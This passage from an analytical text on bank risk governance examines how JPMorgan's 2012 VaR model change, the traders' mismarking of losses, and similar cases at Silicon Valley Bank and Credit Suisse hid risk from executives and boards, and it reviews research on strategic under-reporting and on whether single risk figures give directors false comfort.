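The traders had a reasonable complaint about the old model. According to Hagan, the CIO's losses had not exceeded its 95% VaR once in the previous year. With an accurate 95% model, the chance of such a year is about three in a million. JPMorgan's average of 33 days was slightly stricter than a true 95% VaR, but even at 96% the chance is about four in 100,000. Markets were also unsettled in the second half of 2011, when investors feared that European governments would default. If Hagan remembered correctly, the old figure was almost certainly too high.

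It is harder to say how much too high the old model's VaR was. If daily results follow a bell curve, a VaR 41% too high is really a 99% VaR, and it would have had an 8% chance of a year with no exceptions. A VaR of twice the proper level would have had an 88% chance. The record is therefore consistent with a VaR that should have been halved, but it cannot rule out one that needed a smaller cut. It also describes the portfolio of 2011, before the CIO had bought most of the positions that lost the money.

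Most of the bank models that Berkowitz and O'Brien studied overstated risk, and a bank should be able to replace such a model. But JPMorgan had other reasons to want a lower figure. The CIO was over its limit and had orders to reduce its risk-weighted assets, and the traders who would benefit had commissioned the new model. Because of these incentives, the reviewers should have asked for stronger evidence than usual, but they accepted weaker evidence. The incentives don't prove that anyone set out to produce a false number.

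### Other measures rose

The CIO's risk staff calculated several figures, including VaR, and the others gave a very different impression of the first quarter of 2012.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| CIO VaR, one day | $132 million (old model, late January) | $66 million (new model, 27 January) |
| Net notional amount of the portfolio | $51 billion (end of 2011) | $157 billion (end of March) |
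| Comprehensive Risk Measure, one year | $1.97 billion (early January) | $6.3 billion (late February) |

The Comprehensive Risk Measure estimates how much a portfolio of credit products could lose over a year, at 99.9% confidence, from both defaults and price changes. Supervisors introduced it after the 2008 crisis because one-day VaR missed much of the risk in tranches and similar products. JPMorgan's figure for the Synthetic Credit Portfolio more than tripled in about seven weeks.

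Peter Weiland, the CIO's head of market risk, received the new result at the beginning of March and wrote to a colleague that the numbers looked like "garbage". His suspicion had some basis, since a risk figure that triples in weeks often does contain a mistake. But the head of the bank's modelling group replied that he believed the CIO had sold protection on another $33 billion between January and February, which explained all of the latest increase. Weiland could have settled the matter by checking the positions. Instead, the CIO's staff disputed the calculation and looked for ways to bring the figure down, while the traders kept adding to the portfolio, by about $40 billion in March alone.

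The Comprehensive Risk Measure and VaR describe different periods and probabilities, so $6.3 billion and $66 million do not directly contradict each other. A rough conversion is possible. On a bell curve, a 99.9% loss is 3.09 standard deviations and a 95% loss is 1.645. The square-root rule then multiplies the result by √250, or about 15.8, for a year of 250 trading days:

66 × (3.09 / 1.645) × 15.8 ≈ $1,960 million

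The same calculation turns the old model's $132 million into about $3.9 billion. It ignores defaults and fat tails, both of which would raise the yearly figure, so some gap between this estimate and the Comprehensive Risk Measure is normal. But the new VaR implied a possible loss less than a third as large as the other team's Comprehensive Risk Measure, even though VaR covered the whole CIO and the other team's figure covered only one portfolio. Someone who received both figures had good reason to ask which was wrong.

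The portfolio eventually lost almost exactly the $6.3 billion that the measure had indicated, but this is partly coincidence. The figure described the positions held in late February, and the traders later added to them. It was also a loss that those positions should have exceeded in only one year out of a thousand. When a portfolio loses that much within months, the most likely explanation is that even this alarming figure was too low.

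A simpler measure, which showed how much the CIO would gain or lose if all credit spreads widened by one basis point, also gave a warning. The CIO exceeded its $5 million limit on this measure by more than 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in April. Its managers argued that the measure did not suit their strategy. This was partly true, because the measure assumes that the spreads of strong and weak companies widen by the same amount. The managers asked for a different limit and did not reduce the positions.

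The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's limits and warning levels between January and April 2012. Many were repeats, since a position that stays over a limit breaches it again every day. Still, the count suggests that the bank's risk managers could see the risk despite the new VaR model, since they had plenty of other figures and found a reason to dismiss each one.

The CIO had no limit on the notional size of the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, an obvious control that UBS had also lacked. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012), JPMorgan Chase admitted that scrutiny of the portfolio had not kept up with its growing complexity, and that the CIO had shown poor judgement and communicated poorly with senior management.

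A higher VaR probably would not have stopped the traders by itself. When the old model showed a breach in January, the bank raised the limit, as Lehman had done in 2007. But the temporary limit was due to expire on 31 January, and if VaR had been $132 million or more in February, Dimon and Hogan would have received another request to approve. They would at least have had to ask why a hedge kept needing a higher limit. Most of the other breaches went no further than the CIO or its risk staff, so the change of model removed the one warning that had already reached the chief executive.

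### How the traders hid losses

The new model made the portfolio's risk look smaller, and from late January the traders used a separate method to make its losses look smaller too. Either one alone could have misled a reader of the bank's reports.

Dealers quote separate buying and selling prices for credit derivatives of this kind. Because there is no single official exchange price, a bank has to choose a value for its accounts. The CIO had normally used a value near the midpoint between the two quotes. When the portfolio began to lose money, the traders picked values closer to whichever end of the range made the loss smaller, and eventually some outside it.

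A junior trader, Julien Grout, kept a spreadsheet of the difference between the losses the CIO reported and the losses at midpoint prices. By 16 March, the CIO had reported losses of $161 million for the year so far. At midpoint prices, they would have been $593 million, so the traders had left out $432 million. In a recorded call that day, Iksil told Grout the situation was "getting idiotic".

Backtesting would not have caught this. A loss of $432 million spread evenly over the roughly 35 trading days since late January is about $12 million a day, far below a VaR of $66 million. The test also relied on losses reported by the traders whose risk the bank was measuring. Hagan's point about the year without exceptions has the same weakness, although there is no good evidence that the traders misvalued the portfolio in 2011.

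The losses became harder to hide in April. On 10 April the CIO first estimated the day's loss at $6 million, then raised the estimate to around $400 million about an hour and a half later, after an argument between two traders. That was six times the VaR the new model had given in late January. Banks on the other side of the trades also valued them differently and demanded more collateral (money that covers the other party's losses if a bank fails to pay). The disputed amount peaked at about $690 million. JPMorgan's own investment bank also valued some of the same products differently.

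In July JPMorgan reduced its first-quarter revenue by $660 million because it no longer trusted the traders' valuations. American prosecutors charged Martin-Artajo and Grout with fraud in 2013, but dropped the case before trial in 2017 because they no longer thought they could rely on Iksil's testimony. The restatement and Grout's spreadsheet still show that the reported losses were too small.

### What executives and directors received

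JPMorgan's senior executives could follow VaR from day to day, and they learned of the January breach within a week. Before the new model took effect, they received a warning of the change and an estimate of how it would affect the VaR figure.

The directors were not kept informed in the same way. Their Risk Policy Committee oversaw risk across the bank but relied on what managers chose to present at its meetings. The bank did not need the committee's approval to raise its VaR limit in January. Dimon did know, as he was both chairman of the board and chief executive, and this may have made it less obvious to managers that they still had to inform the other directors.

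A Review Committee of JPMorgan directors examined the board's part in the affair and found that managers had failed to tell the Risk Policy Committee about the portfolio's growing risks in time. The Task Force similarly faulted the CIO for not raising the matter with senior management or the board, according to the magazine CFO. It also thought that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told".

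In late April, as the losses mounted, senior managers ordered several internal reviews of the CIO. They learned that the unit responsible for checking the traders' valuations was ineffective and too close to the traders. This mattered to the Audit Committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, because JPMorgan was about to publish its first-quarter results.

The bank filed its quarterly report on 10 May and announced a loss of about $2 billion since the start of April. According to the SEC's order of September 2013, management stated in the same report that the bank's disclosure controls were effective. The SEC found that managers had not given the Audit Committee the relevant facts in time, so the committee could not properly judge whether the first-quarter results were right. The bank had to restate those results two months later.

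The SEC required JPMorgan to admit the facts in its order, which was unusual because companies that settle normally neither admit nor deny them. The same day, the Federal Reserve Board's *JPMorgan Chase and Co to pay 200 million for oversight* announced a penalty, partly because the bank had failed to tell its directors about risk-management weaknesses that managers had already identified.

The outside directors were told little about the CIO's portfolio while the traders were building it, and there is no sign that a VaR of $66 million reassured them and stopped them from asking questions. Executives and risk managers had the figure and accepted its sudden improvement. Still, a director who looked only at the bank's total VaR after January would have seen no reason to ask about the CIO.

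### The directors' review of themselves

The Review Committee concluded that the board's practices had not fallen below the standard required of directors or caused the losses. It did recommend some improvements to the directors' oversight of risk, several of which the bank had already made.

*JPMorgan's London Whale review* (Gandel, 2013) collected objections to both in-house inquiries. Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the SEC, found it "incomprehensible" that JPMorgan had not given the work to outsiders. Michael Cavanagh, a close colleague of Dimon's, led the Task Force, and the board's own members reviewed its conduct. Pitt thought the help of outside lawyers made little difference because people from the bank were still in charge. He wanted to know how the bank had come to dismantle the risk models that should have protected it, a broader question than why a trading strategy failed.

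In its report, the Task Force placed much of the blame on junior staff and departed executives, including Barry Zubrow, the previous chief risk officer. Michael Pryce-Jones, an analyst at the shareholder group Change to Win, thought the criticism of Zubrow applied equally to the directors on the Risk Policy Committee, and wanted several of them to resign.

Simon Lorne, a former general counsel of the SEC, defended the bank. He argued that an independent review would have added little because regulators were already investigating, and that the board had shown it was serious by cutting Dimon's pay. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, called the arrangement unusual but noted that it was much cheaper.

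JPMorgan Chase told investors that the Review Committee had its own lawyers and expert adviser, examined the documents, interviewed employees, and agreed with the substance of the Task Force's report. That agreement is weaker evidence for the report than it seems, because both groups had an interest in blaming a distant office for failing to pass on bad news.

Later findings by the SEC and the Federal Reserve support the Review Committee's account of what the directors had been told. Neither agency had any reason to shield the board, and both found that managers had kept important facts from it. They did not settle whether the directors should have discovered more themselves. A director could have asked, without understanding hazard rates, how large the CIO's credit portfolio was, whether it had a size limit, and which risk limits the office had broken since the last meeting. At the end of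 March, the portfolio stood at $157 billion and had no size limit, and the office had repeatedly broken several of its risk limits.

Many shareholders held the Risk Policy Committee responsible. At the annual meeting in May 2013, its three longest-serving members kept their seats with about 53% to 59% of the vote, which is very low for unopposed directors of a large company. Two of them, the head of the industrial company Honeywell and the president of the American Museum of Natural History, left the board that July.

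## Comparing risk figures when the model has changed

Directors usually see VaR as a line on a chart, with one point for each month or quarter. If the line falls, the bank may have sold positions, markets may have become calmer, or someone may have changed how VaR is calculated. The chart looks the same in all three cases, but a new method does not change how much the bank could lose.

VaR depends on the model, the positions and the market data, and all three can change between two dates on a chart. If only the model has changed, the difference between the two VaR figures is the effect of that change. If all three have changed, the bank needs further calculations to separate their effects.

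### Splitting the fall at JPMorgan

For JPMorgan's CIO, figures exist under both models for two dates in 2012.

| One-day VaR of the CIO | 27 January | 6 April |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $132 million | $192 million |
| New model | $66 million | $68 million |

Someone who compared the old model's figure for January with the new model's figure for April would have seen VaR fall by $64 million. To find out how much of the fall came from the change of model, one has to run both models on the same day's positions, either January's or April's.

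Using 27 January:

model effect = 66 − 132 = −66

remainder = 68 − 66 = +2

Using 6 April:

model effect = 68 − 192 = −124

remainder = 192 − 132 = +60

Both splits add up to −64. The January split shows the CIO's risk barely changing over the ten weeks. The April split shows it growing by 45%, which the change of model more than offset in the reported figure. The average of the two splits, −95 for the model and +31 for the remainder, does not help anyone decide which model to believe.

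The splits differ because the two models gave different estimates of how much risk the CIO had added in between. The net notional amount of its credit portfolio roughly tripled during the first quarter. The changes since January added $60 million to VaR under the old model and $2 million under the new one. A trader can add large positions without adding much risk if they offset each other, so the new model's estimate was not obviously wrong. But on 10 April the portfolio lost about $400 million in a day, more than twice even the old model's figure. Both models were understating the risk by then, the new one by much more.

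The ratio between two models' results holds only for the positions used to measure it, so it can't be used to keep later results comparable with the old series. In January the new model gave half the old model's figure. Doubling the new model's April result would have given $136 million, but the old model actually gave $192 million.

The remainder still combines the effects of changes in positions and changes in markets. To separate them, the bank would have to run each model on January's positions with April's market data, and on April's positions with January's data. This would add four figures to the four in the table. Most of the $60 million probably came from the new positions, given how fast the portfolio grew, but the bank cannot confirm this from the four figures it has.

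### What each safeguard would have shown

In a parallel run, a bank runs the old and new models side by side for some months before dropping the old one. At JPMorgan, this would have shown the gap between the two figures widening from $66 million to $124 million. A reader could have asked which trades caused the gap without understanding either model. A parallel run would also have worked faster than a backtest, because the two figures can be compared every evening, while a backtest depends on days with large losses.

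A parallel run can't show which model is right. It also costs money, since staff have to maintain two systems, and is tempting to end early when the old model shows a breach. Cost cannot have been a serious obstacle at JPMorgan, which in May published an old-model average for the whole quarter.

Restating history means recalculating past figures with the new model so that the whole chart uses one method. This would have removed the false drop from $132 million to $66 million. But the restated chart alone would have shown directors a nearly flat line from January to April, while the portfolio was growing quickly. A restated chart is only as reliable as the new model, so the board would have needed the old series as well.

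Resetting the limit when the model changes keeps the new model from accidentally loosening a bank's risk policy. If JPMorgan had cut the CIO's limit from $95 million to the equivalent $47.5 million, the CIO would have been 43% over it on 6 April under the new model. That is smaller than the 102% breach under the old model and limit, because the ratio between the two models' figures had changed, but someone would still have had to deal with it. The CIO would have been just inside the $70 million limit that risk staff proposed.

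Independent validation means that people who did not build the model, and do not gain from it, check whether it works. Independence was not enough at JPMorgan, where such a group approved the model after a hurried and limited review. A useful check is to rebuild the calculation from its description and compare the results. A reviewer who had done this for the changes in hazard rates would have got numbers twice as large as the spreadsheet's, and could have found the faulty formula before the model went into use.

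The last safeguard is to separate the approval of a new model from the approval of more risk. When a unit has broken its limit and proposes a model that would end the breach, approving the model also allows the extra risk. Model reviewers have to judge whether the new method is better, but they are poorly placed to judge whether the bank should carry more risk. The bank can leave the breach open under the old model until the unit sells enough to comply or an executive outside the unit approves the excess. Under this rule, JPMorgan's breach would have gone back to Dimon and Hogan when their temporary limit expired.

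### What JPMorgan told investors

JPMorgan's first-quarter results, released on 13 April 2012, gave the CIO's average VaR for the quarter as $67 million and did not mention that the bank had changed the model. On 10 May, when it announced the losses, the bank replaced this figure with $129 million, calculated with the old model. Investors first learned of the new model that day, after the bank had stopped using it. *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (Treasury & Risk, 2012) quotes the bank's explanation that it had gone back to the old model, "which we deemed to be more adequate".

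David Hendler, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, told Treasury & Risk that the lower figure might have encouraged the traders to take bigger positions. This is plausible, since a trader could add a great deal under the new model without getting near the limit. But the traders had started adding to their positions before the new model took effect, and the order to cut risk-weighted assets gave them another motive. It is safer to say that the new model made the trades easier than that it caused them.

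Under Item 305 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, adopted in 1997, a company must explain its reasons when it changes the key features or assumptions of its market-risk model and the effect is material. It must also either restate the previous year's figures under the new method or add figures for both years under the old one. Either way, readers can compare the two years using figures produced by the same method.

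The rule covers annual and quarterly reports, but the $67 million figure appeared in an April earnings release, so the rule did not protect investors who read only that release. By the time JPMorgan filed its quarterly report, it was using the same model as in its last annual report, which made the two reports comparable again. In August 2012, the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* noted concerns that the bank had not adequately disclosed its risks when it changed the CIO's VaR.

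JPMorgan handled a later change better. In early 2013 it changed the VaR method for the same credit portfolio again, adopting at least its fourth model since January 2012. According to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*, the bank said that it made the change for consistency with similar products and that the effect on average VaR was insignificant. This two-sentence explanation told investors that any movement in the figure had some other cause, although it is easier to be open about a change that makes no difference.

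### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets and served mainly technology companies, failed in March 2023. A year earlier, it too had dealt with a breached risk limit by changing the calculation. The measure was economic value of equity rather than VaR. This is today's value of a bank's assets minus today's value of what it owes, and the bank limited how far it could fall if interest rates rose.

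The result depends heavily on how long customers will leave their money in the bank, and nobody knows this in advance. Suppose a bank owns $100 billion of bonds, owes $90 billion to depositors and has equity of $10 billion. The bonds lose 4% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise. The deposits become less of a burden, because the bank keeps cheap money while rates elsewhere are higher. If the bank assumes that deposits stay for about a year and a half, their value falls by roughly 1.5% per point. For a rise of two points,

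change in equity = −(100 × 8%) + (90 × 3%) = −8.0 + 2.7 = −$5.3 billion

This is 53% of the bank's equity. If the bank now assumes that deposits stay for three years,

change in equity = −(100 × 8%) + (90 × 6%) = −8.0 + 5.4 = −$2.6 billion

The reported loss has halved to 26%, although the bank owns the same bonds and owes the same money. If the limit were 30%, a serious breach would no longer appear in the report.

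Silicon Valley Bank also changed its model while in breach of a risk limit. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, the bank had broken its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it adopted "counterintuitive" assumptions about the duration of its deposits, which addressed the breach without reducing the risk. Rates were rising, and customers normally move their money sooner when they can earn more elsewhere. Over the same period the bank also removed hedges against higher rates. After it announced a loss on the sale of bonds, depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the authorities closed the bank the next day.

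This is a clearer case than JPMorgan's in one respect, because Silicon Valley Bank lengthened its assumption when there was good reason to shorten it. At JPMorgan, the CIO's old VaR had probably been too high in 2011, so its staff had a fair argument for changing it. Silicon Valley Bank's new assumption removed one reason to sell some of its long-term bonds or keep the hedges while that was still affordable, but it did not cause the failure, since the bank had bought most of those bonds earlier.

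The directors had little chance of noticing. The review concluded that the risk measures they had set gave them limited insight into the bank's weaknesses, and the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* add that managers had not kept them properly informed. Supervisors knew more than the directors did. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* mention a supervisory report for the fourth quarter of 2021 that showed the bank in breach of its limits on economic value of equity. The Federal Reserve had a reason to blame the bank's managers, because it was examining a failure of its own supervision, but it also criticised its own shift towards lighter oversight, which makes its account more credible.

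Credit Suisse staff got a smaller risk figure for one client, Archegos, by changing the stress-test scenario while keeping the same model. The Swiss bank lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, could not pay what it owed. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board. According to its July 2021 report, Credit Suisse had limited how much it could lose on a client in a stress test. After Archegos exceeded that limit in a scenario with a severe fall in share prices, staff switched to a milder one called "Bad Week".

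A milder scenario is harder to challenge than a lower VaR, because nobody can count exceptions to a stress test. There may be good reasons to use several scenarios, but Archegos had put most of its borrowed money into a few companies, and shares in one of them, ViacomCBS, fell by about half within a week. The investigators found no fraud at Credit Suisse, but blamed managers and risk staff for failing to act on evident dangers.

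### Evidence of under-reporting across banks

Three banks that got into trouble cannot show how common this is, because other banks may change their methods in the same way without suffering a loss. A better test covers many banks, including those that avoided trouble.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) asked in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* whether banks under-report risk when they are short of capital. Their data cover banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A bank with little equity gains most from a low VaR, because it has the most trouble raising the capital that a higher VaR would require.

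Outsiders can't see under-reporting directly, so Begley and colleagues started from a simple identity. Let G be the correct VaR for a confidence level α and positions Λ, given how far prices move and how closely they move together (Σ). The bank has to predict Σ, and it may subtract an amount η from the honest result:

reported = G(α, Λ, predicted Σ) − η

actual = G(α, Λ, realised Σ)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

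actual − reported = [G(α, Λ, realised Σ) − G(α, Λ, predicted Σ)] + η

The bracket is the unintentional error from the model's failure to predict market behaviour, and η is the under-reporting plus some chance. Both lead to more exceptions. The researchers therefore used the number of exceptions in the following quarter as a proxy for the gap, and tested whether it rose when a bank's equity-to-assets ratio fell. If the gap came only from unintentional error, a bank's equity should be unrelated to the number of exceptions after controlling for the quality of its model.

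In the 2014 draft of the study, Begley and colleagues found three times as many exceptions in the quarter after equity had fallen by one standard deviation. An accurate 99% VaR produces about 0.6 exceptions a quarter, so three times as many would be nearly two. The published abstract gives no multiple, only "substantially more violations". The effect was stronger at banks with larger trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain.

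Models built in good faith also fail at those times, as in the autumn of 1998. Falling markets reduce a bank's equity and make its model out of date, so low equity and model failure could occur together without any manipulation. To distinguish manipulation from the effect of falling markets, Begley and colleagues looked at the boundary between the green and yellow backtesting zones in the Basel rules, where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. There is no obvious reason for market turmoil to produce a pattern at that boundary, but they found one that supports the capital incentive as a cause. This makes the study more convincing than a simple correlation, though exceptions are so rare that any such result depends on a fairly small number of bad days.

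The finding can be consistent with the earlier studies in which banks reported too much risk, because a bank may keep a generous margin in good years and let it shrink when capital runs short. For a director, this may be worse than a figure that is always too low, since the margin disappears when the bank most needs it.

Banks can report a lower risk figure without falsifying anything, because the rules leave them choices such as the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the price history. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk differed systematically with these choices, and that banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative options.

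Choosing among models can by itself make a risk figure much too low. Suppose a bank has five defensible models whose estimates are right on average but typically off by 20%, with independent errors. If the bank adopts whichever model gives the lowest VaR, its figure will on average be about 23% too low, or about 31% with ten models. This can happen even if nobody lies, and each model might pass a fair review. A reviewer who sees only the chosen model cannot detect the bias, and should ask how many others the bank tried.

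### Rules for model changes

The US agencies' 2011 guidance on models, usually called SR 11-7, set out a sensible test for adjusted models. The bank should compare both the original and the adjusted version with what actually happened. If the adjusted version does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original. JPMorgan did not apply this test nine months later, when it approved the CIO's model on a partial comparison of about two months.

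The Senate subcommittee recommended that regulators require banks to disclose any model whose introduction substantially lowers measured risk or required capital, and that regulators investigate such models. American capital rules in force since January 2013 meet part of this recommendation by requiring a bank to tell its supervisor promptly about any model change that would materially alter its risk-weighted assets.

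On 17 April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk management. The revised guidance takes a "risk-based" approach, meaning banks should put the most effort into the models that could do the most harm, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which supervises national banks. The FDIC expects the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to its *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* notes that the guidance sets no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) adds that it excludes generative and agentic AI models, but not other kinds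 of AI.

Less prescriptive guidance is reasonable for a small bank with a few simple models. At a large trading bank, the agencies rely on managers to choose the right safeguards, and the CIO's managers had a strong interest in choosing weak ones. SR 11-7 was also guidance rather than law, so the practical difference will depend on what bank examiners ask for.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for managing model risk took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks that have permission to calculate capital with their own models. Each bank must make a named senior executive responsible for its model-risk framework, so directors know whom to ask if VaR halves overnight. The board must decide how much model risk the bank will accept and receive regular reports on it. The principles also call for independent validation.

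Banks can fairly reply that models have to improve and that some improvements lower the figure, as UBS's more detailed price histories did. If supervisors banned every change that reduced measured risk, banks would have to keep models they knew to be wrong. The errors would also accumulate in one direction. Suppose a bank's corrections are 20% each and as likely to go down as up. If only the upward ones are allowed, after five of them its VaR is about two and a half times what it should be.

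The Senate subcommittee asked for disclosure and investigation, not a ban, so this objection does not rule out its recommendation. But it is a reason not to make the investigation so slow or unpleasant that banks stop proposing lower figures.

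## Does a single figure give a board false comfort?

Better rules on model changes help a board only if its directors rely on VaR and would act differently if it were more accurate. Taleb's comparison with a faulty altimeter and Turner's phrase "false assurance" both assume that they do. Written out in full, the critics' argument has four steps:

1. VaR omits some of the largest risks that a bank takes.
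2. Directors believe that VaR covers those risks.
3. Because of this belief, directors leave out questions that they would otherwise have asked.
4. A fuller report would have led them to ask those questions and to act on the answers.

There is little doubt that single figures have left out important risks. VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond its cut-off, and UBS's models showed almost no risk on $50 billion of super senior tranches. The evidence is much weaker for the argument's other three steps, which concern what directors believed, what they failed to ask and what they might have done. Each step also depends on the ones before it. If each of these three has a 70% chance of being true at a particular bank, assuming the earlier steps are true, the whole argument has only about a one-in-three chance.

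### What directors think VaR covers

Some directors may take VaR for the most that the bank could lose, a mistake that a short lesson in statistics would correct. The lesson would not help a director who understands the 95% confidence level but assumes that the calculation includes everything the bank owns. UBS, for example, treated its super senior tranches as hedged before it calculated VaR, and no director could have worked that out from the definition of VaR.

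Experiments on how people judge financial risk give the critics only partial support. In *How do investors judge the risk of financial items?*, Koonce, McAnally and Mercer (2005) ran two studies with MBA students. They combined the textbook view, that people weigh possible outcomes by their probabilities, with factors from the psychologist Paul Slovic's work on hazards, such as whether a risk is new, worrying or controllable. In their working paper, *How Do Investors Judge the Risk of Derivative and Non-Derivative Financial Items?*, they report that these factors affected people's judgements, as did the potential for catastrophe and how much people thought management knew. People also considered derivatives riskier than other items even when the economic exposure was the same.

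If directors think like this, they won't judge risk by a low VaR alone. The word "derivatives" might worry them more than the number reassures them. Labels such as "AAA" or "a hedge", which JPMorgan used for its Synthetic Credit Portfolio, could also reassure them too much. This is an extrapolation, because Koonce and her colleagues tested students rather than directors, and the students judged individual financial items, not the VaR of a whole bank. Experience might make directors harder to mislead, or it might only make them more confident.

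A very precise number may itself give false comfort. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, uses risk models as an example and argues that a reader who sees a figure such as 4.96% is likely to be overconfident about its precision and to anchor on it, meaning that later judgements stay too close to it. The article also says that more data can make people more confident without improving their performance. This is awkward for critics of VaR, because a ten-line report contains more data than a one-line report and so could also give false comfort.

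One possible remedy is to report a range. If daily results followed a bell curve, the sampling error from JPMorgan's 264 days of data would give a range of roughly $57 million to $75 million around the new model's figure of $66 million. The old model gave $132 million for the same positions, far outside that range. A statistical range covers only sampling error, and a director who saw one might wrongly conclude that the bank had dealt with the uncertainty. Printing the results of both models would have been more useful.

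In the cases from 2007 and 2012, the people known to have trusted the figures too much were mostly executives, traders and risk staff, not outside directors. Critics therefore have better evidence that VaR misled banks than that it misled boards.

### Field studies of risk departments

*The risk management of nothing* (Power, 2009) gives a reason to doubt that a director who trusts VaR too much would still ask about other things. The essay is about enterprise risk management (ERM), the practice of managing all of a company's risks together. ERM should in principle stop departments from managing their own risks in isolation, according to a summary of the essay on the blog Eight to Late (2012).

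Power blamed the financial crisis partly on a poor understanding of "risk appetite", the amount of risk a firm is willing to take. He thought a firm's appetite results from a continuing process inside the organisation and involves values as much as metrics. He also wrote that enterprise risk management followed the "logic of the audit trail", so firms concentrated on what they could document and neglected how their risks were connected with those of others.

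This could happen easily with VaR. A risk committee can record in its minutes that VaR was within its limit, and an auditor can check the entry. It is much harder to document a worry about what would happen if every bank tried to sell mortgage securities in the same week. Lehman fits Power's description in one respect, in that it raised its risk appetite to accommodate assets it already owned. But Power did no fieldwork in boardrooms to test his argument.

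For her doctoral thesis, *Enterprise risk management in action* (2006), the management researcher Anette Mikes conducted 75 interviews with senior managers at two large banking groups. Her *Risk Management and Calculative Cultures* distinguishes two approaches to enterprise risk management (ERM). A bank manages risk mainly to increase shareholder value under "ERM by the numbers", and mainly in response to demands for better internal control under "holistic ERM". Mikes suggests that the choice depended partly on a bank's "calculative culture", roughly how its managers think calculations should be used in decisions.

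She then interviewed senior risk officers at 15 international banks between June 2006 and June 2007. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes one group of chief risk officers who considered their models robust and very relevant to decisions. Another group thought models were useful for a narrower set of risks, and encouraged managers to ask veteran experts about the rest. According to *Chief Risk Officers at Crunch Time*, more than half of the officers were frequently involved in firm-wide strategic decisions.

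These findings count against a simple version of the critics' argument. The sceptical officers had risk models too, and their banks kept asking for expert judgement. So a risk figure does not by itself stop people from asking other questions, and how the people using it think also matters.

Mikes's *From counting risk to making risk count* draws on two case studies and 53 further interviews. She remarks that Power's framework had not yet been tested empirically. The interviews are more valuable because she finished them just before the large losses, so nobody could adjust an answer to fit what happened. But a risk officer may describe the department as more open to argument than it is, and Mikes interviewed managers rather than directors.

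In *The usefulness of inaccurate models*, Millo and MacKenzie trace the history of financial risk management from the late 1960s to the early 1990s, focusing on the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for the price of an option. They drew on documents and interviews, as they explain in an earlier version, *Building a boundary object* (2007). They conclude that such methods succeeded mainly because they helped people communicate and organise their work, and less because the results were accurate.

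If Millo and MacKenzie are right, a board can't infer that VaR is accurate just because every large bank has used it for decades. Banks might have kept it even if it were inaccurate, because traders, risk managers and regulators needed a common measure to argue about, which is also a good reason to have one.

### How to tell that nobody asked a question

If board minutes contain no question about mortgages, that is weak evidence that VaR reassured the directors. They may have asked outside the meeting, or never have thought of mortgages at all.

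An e-mail or draft agenda in which someone proposes a check and then drops it because VaR is within its limit would be much better evidence of false comfort. The closest example in the cases described earlier is UBS, which delayed limiting its balance sheet partly because it was confident in its other controls. But the people who delayed were executives rather than board members, and they trusted the whole risk system, not just VaR.

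Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks that hired a chief risk officer went on to take more risk with derivatives between 1995 and 2010, according to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019). Pernell and her colleagues explained this by "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel free to be less careful afterwards. A reassuring VaR could have the same effect, but this evidence is indirect because it concerns hiring an officer rather than reading a number.

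An experiment with directors would be the most direct test. A researcher could give 200 directors the same description of a bank, show half of them a VaR comfortably within its limit, and count how many in each group ask about the size of the credit portfolio. If 50% of the directors without the figure ask and only 30% of those with it do, the difference is nearly three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With 40 directors, the same difference could easily be luck. The main difficulty would be recruiting enough bank directors, who are few and busy.

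### A fuller page for JPMorgan's directors

Suppose JPMorgan's risk department had sent the directors a one-page report on the Chief Investment Office (CIO) in the first week of March 2012. Most of the figures for it already existed.

| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One-day VaR of the CIO, new model | $66 million (27 January) | Limit of $95 million |
| One-day VaR of the CIO, old model | $132 million (27 January) | 39% over the same limit |
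| Possible one-year loss on the credit portfolio, at 99.9% confidence | $6.3 billion | $1.97 billion in early January |
| Net notional amount of the credit portfolio | About $117 billion | $51 billion at the end of 2011; no limit |
| Gain or loss if all credit spreads widen by one basis point | More than $10 million (January) | Limit of $5 million |

The $117 billion is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the roughly $40 billion the traders added in March from the $157 billion they held at the end of that month. The VaR figures are for 27 January, the last date before March with published results from both models. A real report would have used the previous evening's positions.

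A director could have seen the problem without any mathematics. The portfolio was meant to be a hedge, yet it had more than doubled in two months, and its possible loss had tripled. The office was within its VaR limit only because of the new model.

Such a page is easy to design after the event. In March 2012 the CIO was one of many units, and the bank could not have sent its directors a page on each, so it would have needed a rule, made in advance, for choosing which units to show them. The rule might have covered any unit with a new model that cut VaR by more than a quarter, or any unit where a major risk measure had doubled since the last meeting, and the CIO would have met both conditions.

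The stronger objection is that JPMorgan's executives and risk managers had most of these figures and let the trading continue. But they didn't all have the same ones. Dimon and Hogan knew about the VaR breach and the new model, but most of the other breaches were known only within the CIO or its risk staff. Some of the executives and risk managers also had reasons to want the trading to continue, whereas the outside directors had no trades to defend. So the executives' failure to act is weaker evidence of how directors would have responded than it first appears.

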